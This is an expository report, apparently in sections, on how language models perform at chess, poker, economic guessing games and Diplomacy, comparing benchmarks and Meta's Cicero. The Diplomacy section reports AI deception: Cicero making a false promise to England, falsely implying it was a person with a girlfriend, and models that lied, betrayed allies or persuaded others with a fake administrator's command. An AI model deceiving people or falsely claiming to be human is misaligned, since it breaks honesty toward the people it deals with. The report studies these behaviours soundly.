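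The Kaggle results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report cover only chess, poker and Werewolf, so they include no Go ratings for general-purpose models. Evidence of how well those models play Go would have to come from games played through an ordinary harness, without help from a Go program. A language model fine-tuned on Go, or joined to a Go network as Queen is to Leela, is a different case. Bhaskar and colleagues expect their method to work wherever a strong expert network exists, and Go has had such networks for years. If the method produced a strong Go player, most of its strength might again come from the network inside it, and its rating would be little evidence of what Astra or Gemini can do.

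### A match that would settle the question

Twenty games against a club player rated 1,600 would be enough to resolve the largest disagreement about chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro should score about 93% if it plays at about 2,040 on the FIDE scale, as the Lichess-based leaderboard implies, and about 7% if its FIDE strength is closer to 1,149.

A precise rating needs more games. By the formula Kolasani and colleagues use, the standard error of a rating from n evenly matched games is about 347/√n, ignoring draws. With Queen's 32 games, the 95% margin would be at least about 120 points either way. Narrowing it to 50 points takes about 185 games.

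A convincing match could therefore pit one fixed version of a model against 20 players with established FIDE ratings between 1,600 and 2,200, with ten slow games against each. The model would get the FEN string and the record of moves, but no list of legal moves, and it could not run code. A second illegal move would lose the game, as under FIDE's rules. The players should be able to study the model's earlier games and should earn money for each win, like Niemeijer in his Stratego match, so that they have a reason to look for its weaknesses. The same design would work for Go, with players of known rank.

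## Poker and reasoning about what an opponent will do

Poker tests how well a language model reasons about other players. Unlike in chess, a player can't find a good move without knowing something about the opponent, because the value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent would call it with.

Reasoning about an opponent in poker draws on the ability to compute an equilibrium, predict what a particular opponent will do, and act on that prediction. Prediction helps when the opponent plays badly, but a player can predict correctly and then choose a move that ignores the prediction. Most poker results reflect a mix of all three abilities, but small games can test each one separately.

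### Why a good player bluffs

Suppose one bet remains in a poker hand and the pot holds $100. The bettor has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one the other half. The opponent's middling hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet $100 or check, which means betting nothing and showing the cards.

If the bettor bets only with the strong hand, an opponent who has noticed this will fold to every bet. The bettor then wins the $100 pot half the time, for an average of $50. Suppose the bettor also bets with half of the worthless hands, so that a third of all bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, and so breaks even on average. An opponent who folds also gains nothing, and the bettor takes the pot in the 75% of hands with a bet. Either way, the bettor averages $75.

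At equilibrium the opponent calls half the time. A bettor who never bluffs still averages $75 a hand against that opponent, because strong hands win $100 or $200 with equal probability and bluffs only break even. Never bluffing therefore costs nothing against a fixed equilibrium player, but it costs $25 a hand against someone who adapts. The most precise poker tests of language models use an opponent that doesn't adapt, so they miss this kind of weakness.

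### The PokerBattle.ai cash game

In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit Texas hold'em against one another for five days on PokerBattle.ai, a site built by Max Pavlov. Each started with $100,000 in play money and played 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. The blinds were $10 and $20, and four nine-player tables ran at once. All the models received the same initial prompt.

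TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and xAI's Grok with $28,796. Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll, almost exactly the $99,128 that the top three made between them. Llama put money into more than 60% of pots and rarely folded, and the other models soon tried to play as many hands against it as they could.

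Poker players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 won 48, while strong professionals win around 5. The gap reflects o3's opponents and the size of the sample more than o3's skill.

Players of no-limit hold'em commonly assume that luck gives results a standard deviation of about 100 big blinds per 100 hands. Over 3,799 hands, or 38 blocks of 100, the standard error of a win rate is therefore 100/√38, or about 16 big blinds per 100 hands. A single lost pot can shift the win rate nearly as much. van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes a hand in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put in 500 big blinds with a pair of queens against o3's aces. Losing that much lowers a win rate over 3,799 hands by 13 big blinds per 100 hands.

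o3's win rate was three standard errors above zero, so it probably did have an edge over this particular field. Its lead over Claude was 4 big blinds per 100 hands and its lead over Grok was 10, while the standard error of the difference between two such players is about 23. The order of the top three therefore tells us almost nothing. Moonshot's Kimi K2 lost 18 per 100 hands, which could easily be bad luck.

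Detecting an edge of 5, the size of a strong professional's, requires a standard error of about 2.5. That takes (100/2.5)² = 1,600 blocks, or 160,000 hands, which is 42 tournaments of this length. Even then, a player with a true edge of 5 would fall short of the two-standard-error threshold half the time.

Later contests among models have been larger but have the same problem. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Even a model that played all of them would have a standard error of about 7. *Poker Arena* ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models and also scored them on nine skills, such as choosing the size of a bet. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but ranked fifth on the skills. Some of its winnings may have been luck, or the nine skills may leave out much of what wins money.

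### Taking the luck out

Google's Kaggle Game Arena held a heads-up (two-player) poker tournament from 2 to 4 February 2026 among the top eight models on its leaderboard. Google's Kelly said the aim was to test whether models could overcome the luck of the deal by inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their styles.

Heads-up play also allows a simple correction for luck. Organisers of early computer poker competitions dealt the same cards twice and swapped the seats, so each program played both sides of every deal and neither had better cards overall. This duplicate method doesn't remove all the luck, because a program may still happen to bluff when its opponent has a strong hand.

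*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of the same name for reducing the effect of luck on measured results. After each random event, such as the deal of a card, it compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. It does the same for the random choices of a player whose strategy is known. Each correction averages out to zero, so the method doesn't favour either side, even if the estimates are poor. It also averages over all the hands that the player with the known strategy could have held, instead of using only the actual hand.

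Correcting for luck turned GPT-5.4's win against GTO Wizard AI, one of the strongest poker programs in the world, into a loss. Over 5,000 hands, the model won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced this to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracted 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's random choices that happened to favour the model, leaving a loss of 17.8.

These matches suggest that the assumed standard deviation of 100 is too low for heads-up play. For the nine strongest models, the raw and corrected results typically differed by about 23 big blinds per 100 hands, which over 5,000 hands implies a standard deviation of around 160. Heads-up results swing more because players fold less than they do at a full table. Without a correction, heads-up matches need even more than 160,000 hands to detect a small edge.

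### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools, set up these matches to compare models with its own program, GTO Wizard AI. The program uses self-play and search to approximate an equilibrium strategy. As evidence of the program's strength, the company cites a 150,000-hand match in 2022 in which it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

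Provost and colleagues tested 14 language models in March 2026. The models received a text description of each hand, could not use a calculator or other tools, and had to state their reasoning briefly. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same opponent in April and May, with and without rules written by expert players. All the results in the table are luck-adjusted, and the standard errors for the leading models are mostly between 2 and 5.

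| Player | Set-up | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high reasoning) | Expert rules | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Expert rules | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert rules | −8.7 |
| No language model | Expert rules alone | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high reasoning) | Plain prompt | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | Plain prompt | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain prompt | −17.0 |
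| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | Plain prompt | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain prompt | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain prompt | −30.8 |
| Grok 4 | Plain prompt | −60.0 |
| Program that folds whenever it faces a bet | | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | Plain prompt | −136.2 |
| Program that plays at random | | −284.9 |

Language models have improved quickly at poker. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost more than twice as much as a program that always folded, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much as GPT-4. But every model lost, and Grok 4 lost about as much as the program that always folded.

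Li and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3, and suggest that deeper reasoning may sometimes hurt by giving a model more factors to weigh without a way to rank them. But the gap is only 1.8, with a standard error of almost 5, so it may be due to chance.

None of these scores measures exploitability, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents. Provost and colleagues therefore distinguish mistakes that lose money against a perfect opponent from mistakes in how often a player chooses each reasonable action, and their benchmark detects only the first kind. The bettor who never bluffs makes the second kind and would get a perfect score.

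Provost and colleagues nevertheless found signs of this weakness in the models. The models vary their play much less than the program does, and seem to think about the hand they hold rather than all the hands they might hold. When an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold whenever GPT-5.3 raised again. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (August 2026) likewise finds that a model can write fluent and accurate poker commentary while getting wrong how often to choose each action.

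Players of known strength would be a better test of exploitability. dev.fun (2026), a company that runs public contests between AI agents, announced in June that the best agents in its Poker Arena tournament would face the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates. But competitors could give their agents poker solvers, so even a win would not have shown how well a language model plays without one.

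### Misread cards and plans not followed

Some of the models' mistakes come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3, the best model in the March test, misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if the suits matched. Matching suits make a flush more likely, so the model overvalued its cards and carried the error through the rest of the hand. GPT-4 once read a board with three fives as five of a kind. Claude Opus 4.6, holding three fours, described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

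The poker player Victoria Livschitz found similar errors when she analysed the reasoning that PokerBattle.ai had logged. According to van der Hoeven's summary of her analysis, the better models played the opening round much like regular human players, but their play got worse once shared cards appeared on the table. Some models misstated their hands or the size of a bet and then used the mistake to justify an aggressive move.

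Livschitz also found that the stronger models tracked how often each opponent entered pots or raised, and tried to exploit those habits. But they made large adjustments based on a few hands, and seldom used the most reliable evidence, the cards that opponents had shown at the end of earlier hands. They rarely planned a bluff, and many apparent bluffs came from misread cards. Yet they often called because they expected the others to bluff.

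TechRadar took the same tournament as a sign that the models were "learning in real time how to navigate ambiguity". The models did adapt to Llama, whose habits were easy to spot. But they misjudged their other opponents, who hardly bluffed, and should have folded to them more often.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model's action contradicts its own reasoning. It tested models at limit hold'em, where the rules fix bet sizes, and Leduc hold'em, a version of poker with only a few cards. A standard equilibrium-finding algorithm beat every model, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. But GPT-4o beat two of three programs that had learned to play without aiming at an equilibrium, by 41.5 and 60.5 chips, and lost to the third by 22. So a player that loses to an equilibrium strategy can still profit from opponents who make mistakes.

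Li and colleagues suspect that models have learned the right concepts but apply the wrong one. For example, a model may have to weigh pot odds that favour a call against an opponent's earlier bets that favour a fold. The researchers wrote code that works out facts about the hand, such as its strength and how much pressure the opponent has applied, then selects relevant advice from a library covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. The code also limits how much the model can commit with a given hand. A pair of middling strength, for instance, might justify calling one or two bets, but not three.

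With this help GPT-5.5 cut its losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The rules alone also lost 13.2, so the combination did better than either part. The comparison with the rules alone probably overstates the model's contribution, because the version without a model always took the first action on an unranked list of acceptable ones, and a more sensible way of choosing might have lost less.

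Li and colleagues call the result expert-level play "without training or solvers". No solver runs during the game, but the experts who wrote the library had studied solvers for years, and the library includes tables of how often to play each opening hand. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better strategic advice and how much from code that never misreads a card. Either way, the model's weights stayed the same, so a good part of the loss under a plain prompt came from failing to use what the model already knew or could have worked out.

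### Other card games

Small studies of other card games fit the same pattern. In Coup, each player has two hidden cards and may claim to hold others, and anyone who doubts a claim can challenge it. Imran had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini play 53 games. The stronger reasoning models tended to win more often and make more successful challenges. All the models sometimes lied. The games were split between several models and between versions with and without discussion, so they can show a tendency but not how large it is.

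Balatro is a video game based on poker hands, with no opponent to predict. In September 2026 a bot that used GPT-6 Astra for strategy and Python code for calculation repeatedly beat the game on what players widely consider its hardest combination of settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*. The bot's creator, Jacopo Attolini, withdrew his initial claim that it won "reliably", and viewers pointed out blunders. The result is evidence that a recent model, using code for calculation, can manage risk over a long game of chance, but poker also requires reasoning about opponents.

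### Guessing what others will guess

When a model loses at poker, it is hard to tell whether it misjudged its opponent or miscounted its outs, the cards that would improve its hand. Economists study reasoning about others with much simpler games. In the best-known one, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition to guess which faces other readers would find prettiest.

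A player who assumes that everyone else picks at random expects an average of 50 and so picks 33. A player who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects 22 picks 15. Economists call this level-k reasoning. Level 0 plays naively, level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. Zero is the only equilibrium, because it is the only number that everyone can pick without anyone wanting to change.

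But people who pick 0 usually lose. Rosemarie Nagel reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) that her participants' first guesses averaged about 37. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a guess of 22 would have been off by 3 and a guess of 0 by 25. *Financial Times* readers reasoned further in a 1997 contest, where guesses averaged about 19 and the winning number was 13. The best guess is one step ahead of the crowd, so a player has to predict how far the crowd will reason. A player who can do that but can't compute the equilibrium will beat one who can only compute the equilibrium.

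Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated a series of these experiments with language models in *Strategizing with AI*. Most of the models, but not Meta's Llama, picked lower numbers than people had picked in the same settings. They also changed their guesses according to how sophisticated the prompt said their opponents were, which suggests that they were predicting opponents and not just reciting the answer 0. A lower number isn't necessarily better, because a model that expects ordinary people to reason like economists will guess too low.

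The models did worse in the version with two players. With guesses a and b, the target is two-thirds of their average, or (a + b)/3, and the lower guess is always closer to it. If one player picks 10 and the other 40, for example, the target is about 17. Guessing zero therefore never loses, and a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's guess. The models could adjust to a description of their opponents, but they missed this simple consequence of the rules and did not consistently choose zero.

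Models seem to do these calculations better when they reason before answering. In 2026 the blogger weyxie tested three of Anthropic's models on small games in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*. All three did badly when they had to answer immediately. With time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 found the equilibrium or came close, even as the games became more complicated, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 still did poorly. The blogger expects that larger models with more computing time will master poker too. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar advantage for the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which ranked highest among 22 models in most games. It also found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped some models but not others.

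### Repeated games

Players who meet repeatedly can learn from each other's past moves. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models play ten-round games with two options each. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If its opponent defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated for the rest of the game.

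GPT-4 did worse when the players had to coordinate. Suppose two people score only if they choose the same option. One option pays the first player 10 and the second 7, and the other pays them 7 and 10. People often alternate between the two, which gives each an average of 8.5. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing the option that paid it more, even when its opponent alternated. In this example, both players would then score in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 would average 5.

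When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast its opponent's next choice, it recognised after a few rounds that the opponent was alternating. It predicted correctly but didn't use the prediction to choose its own moves. Asking it to forecast first and then move improved its coordination, including with human players. The failure was therefore mostly in acting on the prediction. Models that lead states in simulated nuclear crises face the same problem when they forecast a rival's next step before choosing their own.

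In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The number of copies of each strategy rose or fell from one phase to the next according to its success. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

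The probability that the match ends after each round changes what a sensible player should do. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the exploited partner 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. If the match continues with probability δ after each round, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 3/(1 − δ), while defecting from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. With a 10% chance of ending, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. With a 75% chance of ending, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.3.

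The models survived in these tournaments and sometimes multiplied. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous when most opponents were hostile. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a defection. In almost 32,000 written explanations of their moves, the models discussed how long the match was likely to last and what the opponent was probably doing. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning influenced the models' choices. The opponents were programs and other models, so the tournaments don't show how well the models would predict people.

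### Have the models seen the game before?

The prisoner's dilemma and the beauty contest appear in many textbooks, so a model may recall the standard answer without working anything out. Akata and colleagues renamed the options J and F, but this is a weak test of reasoning because a model can still recognise the payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end, which makes a single memorised rule less useful.

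Another way is to change the rules so that the textbook answer is wrong. If the winning guess in the beauty contest is 20 more than two-thirds of the average, the equilibrium is 60, because two-thirds of 60 is 40 and 40 + 20 = 60. A model that still answers 0 is reciting the textbook answer, while one that answers 60 can compute an equilibrium but may still misjudge what people will guess.

Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, built a trading card game with public rules but a secret set of 30 cards. A model reads what each card does when it plays, but can't have learned good strategies for these cards from the internet. Two players use fighters, spells and traps to reduce each other's life points to zero. The model's opponent is a simple program that tries each legal move, plays the rest of the game at random many times, and picks the move that wins most often.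 The program can't see the model's hand, and it plays better when it runs more simulations.

Across 17 models, the average win rate was 35.8% when the program ran one simulation per move, 13.1% with five and 2.5% with 1,000. These were mostly small or mid-sized models of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Qwen3. Part of their weakness came from formatting, because the harness played a random legal move whenever it couldn't find an exact legal move in the required tags. Accepting looser answers raised the win rates considerably. The benchmark shows that these models were bad at an unfamiliar card game under strict conditions, but it did not test the models of late 2026.

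Alrashed and colleagues also measured how much prior exposure helps. They fine-tuned SmolLM3, a small language model, on a mixture of ordinary text and 2,000 examples of expert play, and its win rate against the five-simulation program rose from 16% to 30%. They call this exposure contamination and use it to question good results on famous games, though it could equally be called practice. Because so little game-specific data had this effect, a rise in a model's poker results from one release to the next could come from more poker in the training data as easily as from better reasoning about opponents.

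## Alliances in Diplomacy, compared with Cicero

Diplomacy players, like poker players, have to predict what their opponents will do, but they also need help from the people they are trying to beat. Researchers use the game to study AI because players must plan moves and decide whom to trust at the same time.

### How the game works

Seven players each control a European power in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs. Everyone then secretly submits orders, which all take effect together.

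A unit (an army or a fleet) can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of one, and each support adds one. An army that attacks a region held by a single unit therefore fails alone, but with one supporting unit it wins by two to one.

The supporting unit can belong to another player. Most players start with only three units, so they often have to ask a neighbour for support, which the neighbour is not obliged to give. The neighbour may instead attack the region the army has just left. Unlike the hidden team in Werewolf, players don't have to lie, but each must decide when a betrayal is worth the loss of trust.

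Games often end at a time limit without an outright winner. Each player's score is then the square of their supply centre count, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. If five surviving players hold 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, the leader scores 144/300, or 48%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### How Cicero plays

Meta's Cicero is a specialised system that combines a language model with a planning program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they could not rely on self-play alone because it can settle on habits that no human ally would understand. They had already seen this in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, where a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player games did poorly when playing with several people.

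Cicero first predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation, using a network trained to imitate human players. Imitation alone is easy to fool. For example, Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes a player who thanks the program for agreeing to move its unit out of Paris. In past games such messages usually followed a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even when doing so is a blunder.

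Cicero then corrects its predictions by planning. It assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to behave like a typical human in that situation. In symbols, each player maximises:

expected value − λ × (divergence from human-like play)

In each round of planning, the program multiplies the imitation network's probability for each action by e^(value/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human play, while a small λ favours the actions with the highest value.

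Suppose a neighbour has promised to retreat, and the network predicts a 90% chance of a retreat and a 10% chance of an attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to the neighbour and λ is 0.05, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4, which brings its probability to 45%. Cicero can therefore doubt a promise by considering whether the neighbour would gain from breaking it, without a lie detector.

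Next, Cicero chooses its own orders as the best reply to these predictions. For its conversation partner, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most among those the partner might plausibly accept. Bakhtin and colleagues call these two sets of orders an intent.

Finally, the language model writes messages to fit the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's support, for example, the message may ask for that support. The model learned to do this from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. The researchers had labelled each message with the orders it implied. Experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the intent. Filters then remove nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for instance by revealing an attack. Cicero plans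 again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

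Meta did not tell the players that one of their opponents was a program. In earlier experiments without negotiation, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero's result therefore came against league players who took it for a person, and doesn't show that it could beat the world's best players or people who knew they were playing a program.

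### Tactics or persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which the human players knew that some opponents were Cicero. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games (99/7) if it had been no better than the humans. Its advantage was therefore much smaller than 20 wins out of 24 suggests.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had the human players enter their planned orders before each round of talks and recorded Cicero's plans automatically. They considered an attempt successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. They also counted broken commitments, meaning messages that promised a move the sender then didn't make.

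| Sender | Recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were thus about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's plans. Some of this difference may be due to players' distrust of a program rather than weak arguments from Cicero. Players could identify Cicero fairly reliably by the end of a game, and they sent it 273 of the 318 messages they admitted were lies.

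Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three could talk normally. In others, only their messages about moves were delivered, or their messages were replaced with random ones from old games. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

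These games suggest that Cicero's strength came mostly from its planning program. But all seven players were copies that already predicted one another well, so the games can't show how Cicero would have done among people if it had stayed silent.

### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta also claimed that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", according to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues called Cicero "an expert liar" after examining Meta's game logs.

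Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Meta researcher Mike Lewis argued that Cicero's messages match its plans at the time, but that it sometimes changes those plans. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after it had planned the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero* notes that Cicero could in theory have changed its plan between each pair of messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception.

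Cicero's design makes both accounts partly right. The language model worked from Cicero's real intent, so no component was designed to invent lies. But this applied only to the current turn, because a network that imitates people supplied the intents for later turns. The contradiction filter caught only 65% of the messages it should have removed, and the filter that protected Cicero's prospects could block an honest warning. These gaps allowed Cicero to make false promises that helped it win, whether or not it had planned them as lies.

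After being offline for a while, Cicero gave another player an excuse that implied it was a person with a girlfriend. This claim about itself was false whatever moves Cicero intended, so a change of plan cannot explain it.

Cicero may still have been more honest than the people it played. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people broke commitments to one another about twice as often as Cicero broke its commitments to them. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real. People nevertheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

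### General-purpose models at the table

Cicero needed tens of thousands of human games and a planning program made for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play without Diplomacy-specific training. It describes the board in text and lists each unit's nearest enemies, legal moves and the supply centres within reach. It also keeps a private diary for each model and labels every relationship on a scale from enemy to ally. If a model submits an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if that fails, the unit holds. With this help, a 24-billion-parameter model can finish a game for about $1.

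Duffy and colleagues tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model of that size. The score is the number of years a model survives (25 for a winner) plus its supply centres, and a winner also gets the years left before the 1925 limit. Surviving to 1925 with ten centres scores 25 + 10 = 35, and winning in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2 with 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The small models Mistral-Small and Gemma 3 12B scored 31.1 and 29.4. The leaders' margins of error were around three points, so the test separates large models from small ones but doesn't show which of the leaders is best. It covers only France, an easy power to play, and only models available by mid-2025. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could do much better.

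The harness's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Duffy and colleagues found that small models wasted many turns by holding their units in place. Increasingly strong advice to attack cut Mistral-Small's share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three. The opponents were weak, so it is unclear whether such aggression would work against players who punish overextended units.

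Full games take a lot of computation and their results vary widely, so Duffy and colleagues also replayed single critical positions 30 to 120 times while changing one thing, such as the prompt. This takes about an eightieth of the computation of full games. More of a small model's orders succeeded when it was given a short list of its possible moves, more explanation and examples, and no record of earlier orders. Past orders tended to influence models even when the situation had changed.

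They tested persuasion in the same way. In one position every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win some of them over. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey shifted relationships more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive models.

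These results show that one small model is easy to manipulate, but they don't show that the persuaders could sway people. They also measure changes in a relationship label, which are easier to obtain than the changes in orders that Wongkamjan and colleagues counted.

### Whether deceit pays

In June 2025, the media company Every live-streamed *AI Diplomacy*, in which 18 language models played in games of seven. Every reported that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". It described o3 as scheming and manipulative, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. Reluctance to betray can be a handicap in a game with one winner, as reluctance to lie can be in bargaining.

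Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models kept their promises, and their results only weakly support the idea that deceit helps a model win. With GPT-4o as the judge, Kimi K2 broke 51.2% of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2%, yet their scores were only about one point apart. Both models broke promises of support far more often than promises to stay neutral.

A model can also break a promise by mistake. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and orders to support another unit were especially likely to fail. A model that meant to help an ally but wrote an impossible order would seem to have betrayed it. The models' rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76% because Cicero's figure is a share of all messages, while theirs are shares of promises.

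### DipLLM and the game without talks

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, DipLLM, to play the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. A player may control dozens of units with about 26 possible orders each, so choosing all the orders at once is very hard. DipLLM chooses for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. Its training examples came from games played by an older Diplomacy program, and a planning method like Cicero's estimated how good each order was.

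In games among several programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with standard errors of 0.3 points or less. Neither used search during play. DipLLM also won more than its equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that did use search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% of Cicero's training data.

The comparison covers Cicero's moves but not its negotiation, and DipLLM did not play against people. Most of DipLLM's strength came from fine-tuning. Against six copies of the older program, the language model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once without fine-tuning. Choosing orders one unit at a time raised this to 9.9%, still below an equal one-seventh share, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 29.4%.

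### What a fair match would need

None of these studies tested a general-purpose model against Cicero or strong human players in full Diplomacy, which includes negotiation. The closest test used an agent that Xu and colleagues built by prompting a language model without training it. In games without negotiation, the agent did so badly against the specialised programs that they left it out of their main comparison.

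A match against Cicero is feasible because Meta has released the code. One model could play against six copies of Cicero, taking each of the seven powers equally often because the choice of power strongly affects the results. If the model's true win rate were 25%, about 100 games would give an 80% chance of showing that it wins more than an equal share of 14.3%. Duffy and colleagues spent $250 on 20 games with o3. At that rate, 98 games, or 14 with each power, would cost roughly $1,200, plus the cost of running Cicero.

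Strong human opponents would cost far more. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player at least $70 a game, so filling six seats in 98 games would cost over $41,000. The organisers would also have to keep people from ganging up on the program. They could tell everyone that any seat might hold a program, and vary the number of programs from game to game. They could also play half the games without negotiation and, in the other half, record everyone's planned orders before each negotiation. This would show whether the model won through its moves or by changing other players' minds.

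## Lying and detecting lies in social deduction games

Diplomacy players can do well without lying, but in a social deduction game some players have to lie from the start. The game secretly divides players into a small team whose members know one another and a larger team whose members know only their own roles. The larger team tries to identify the smaller team by talking and voting, while the smaller team tries to blend in. Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is the classic example. Blood on the Clocktower also gives every player a special power.

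In social deduction games, the minority has to lie convincingly, while the majority has to combine clues, some of them false, and decide whom to believe. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, and a single win rate doesn't show the difference.

### How the rules favour one side

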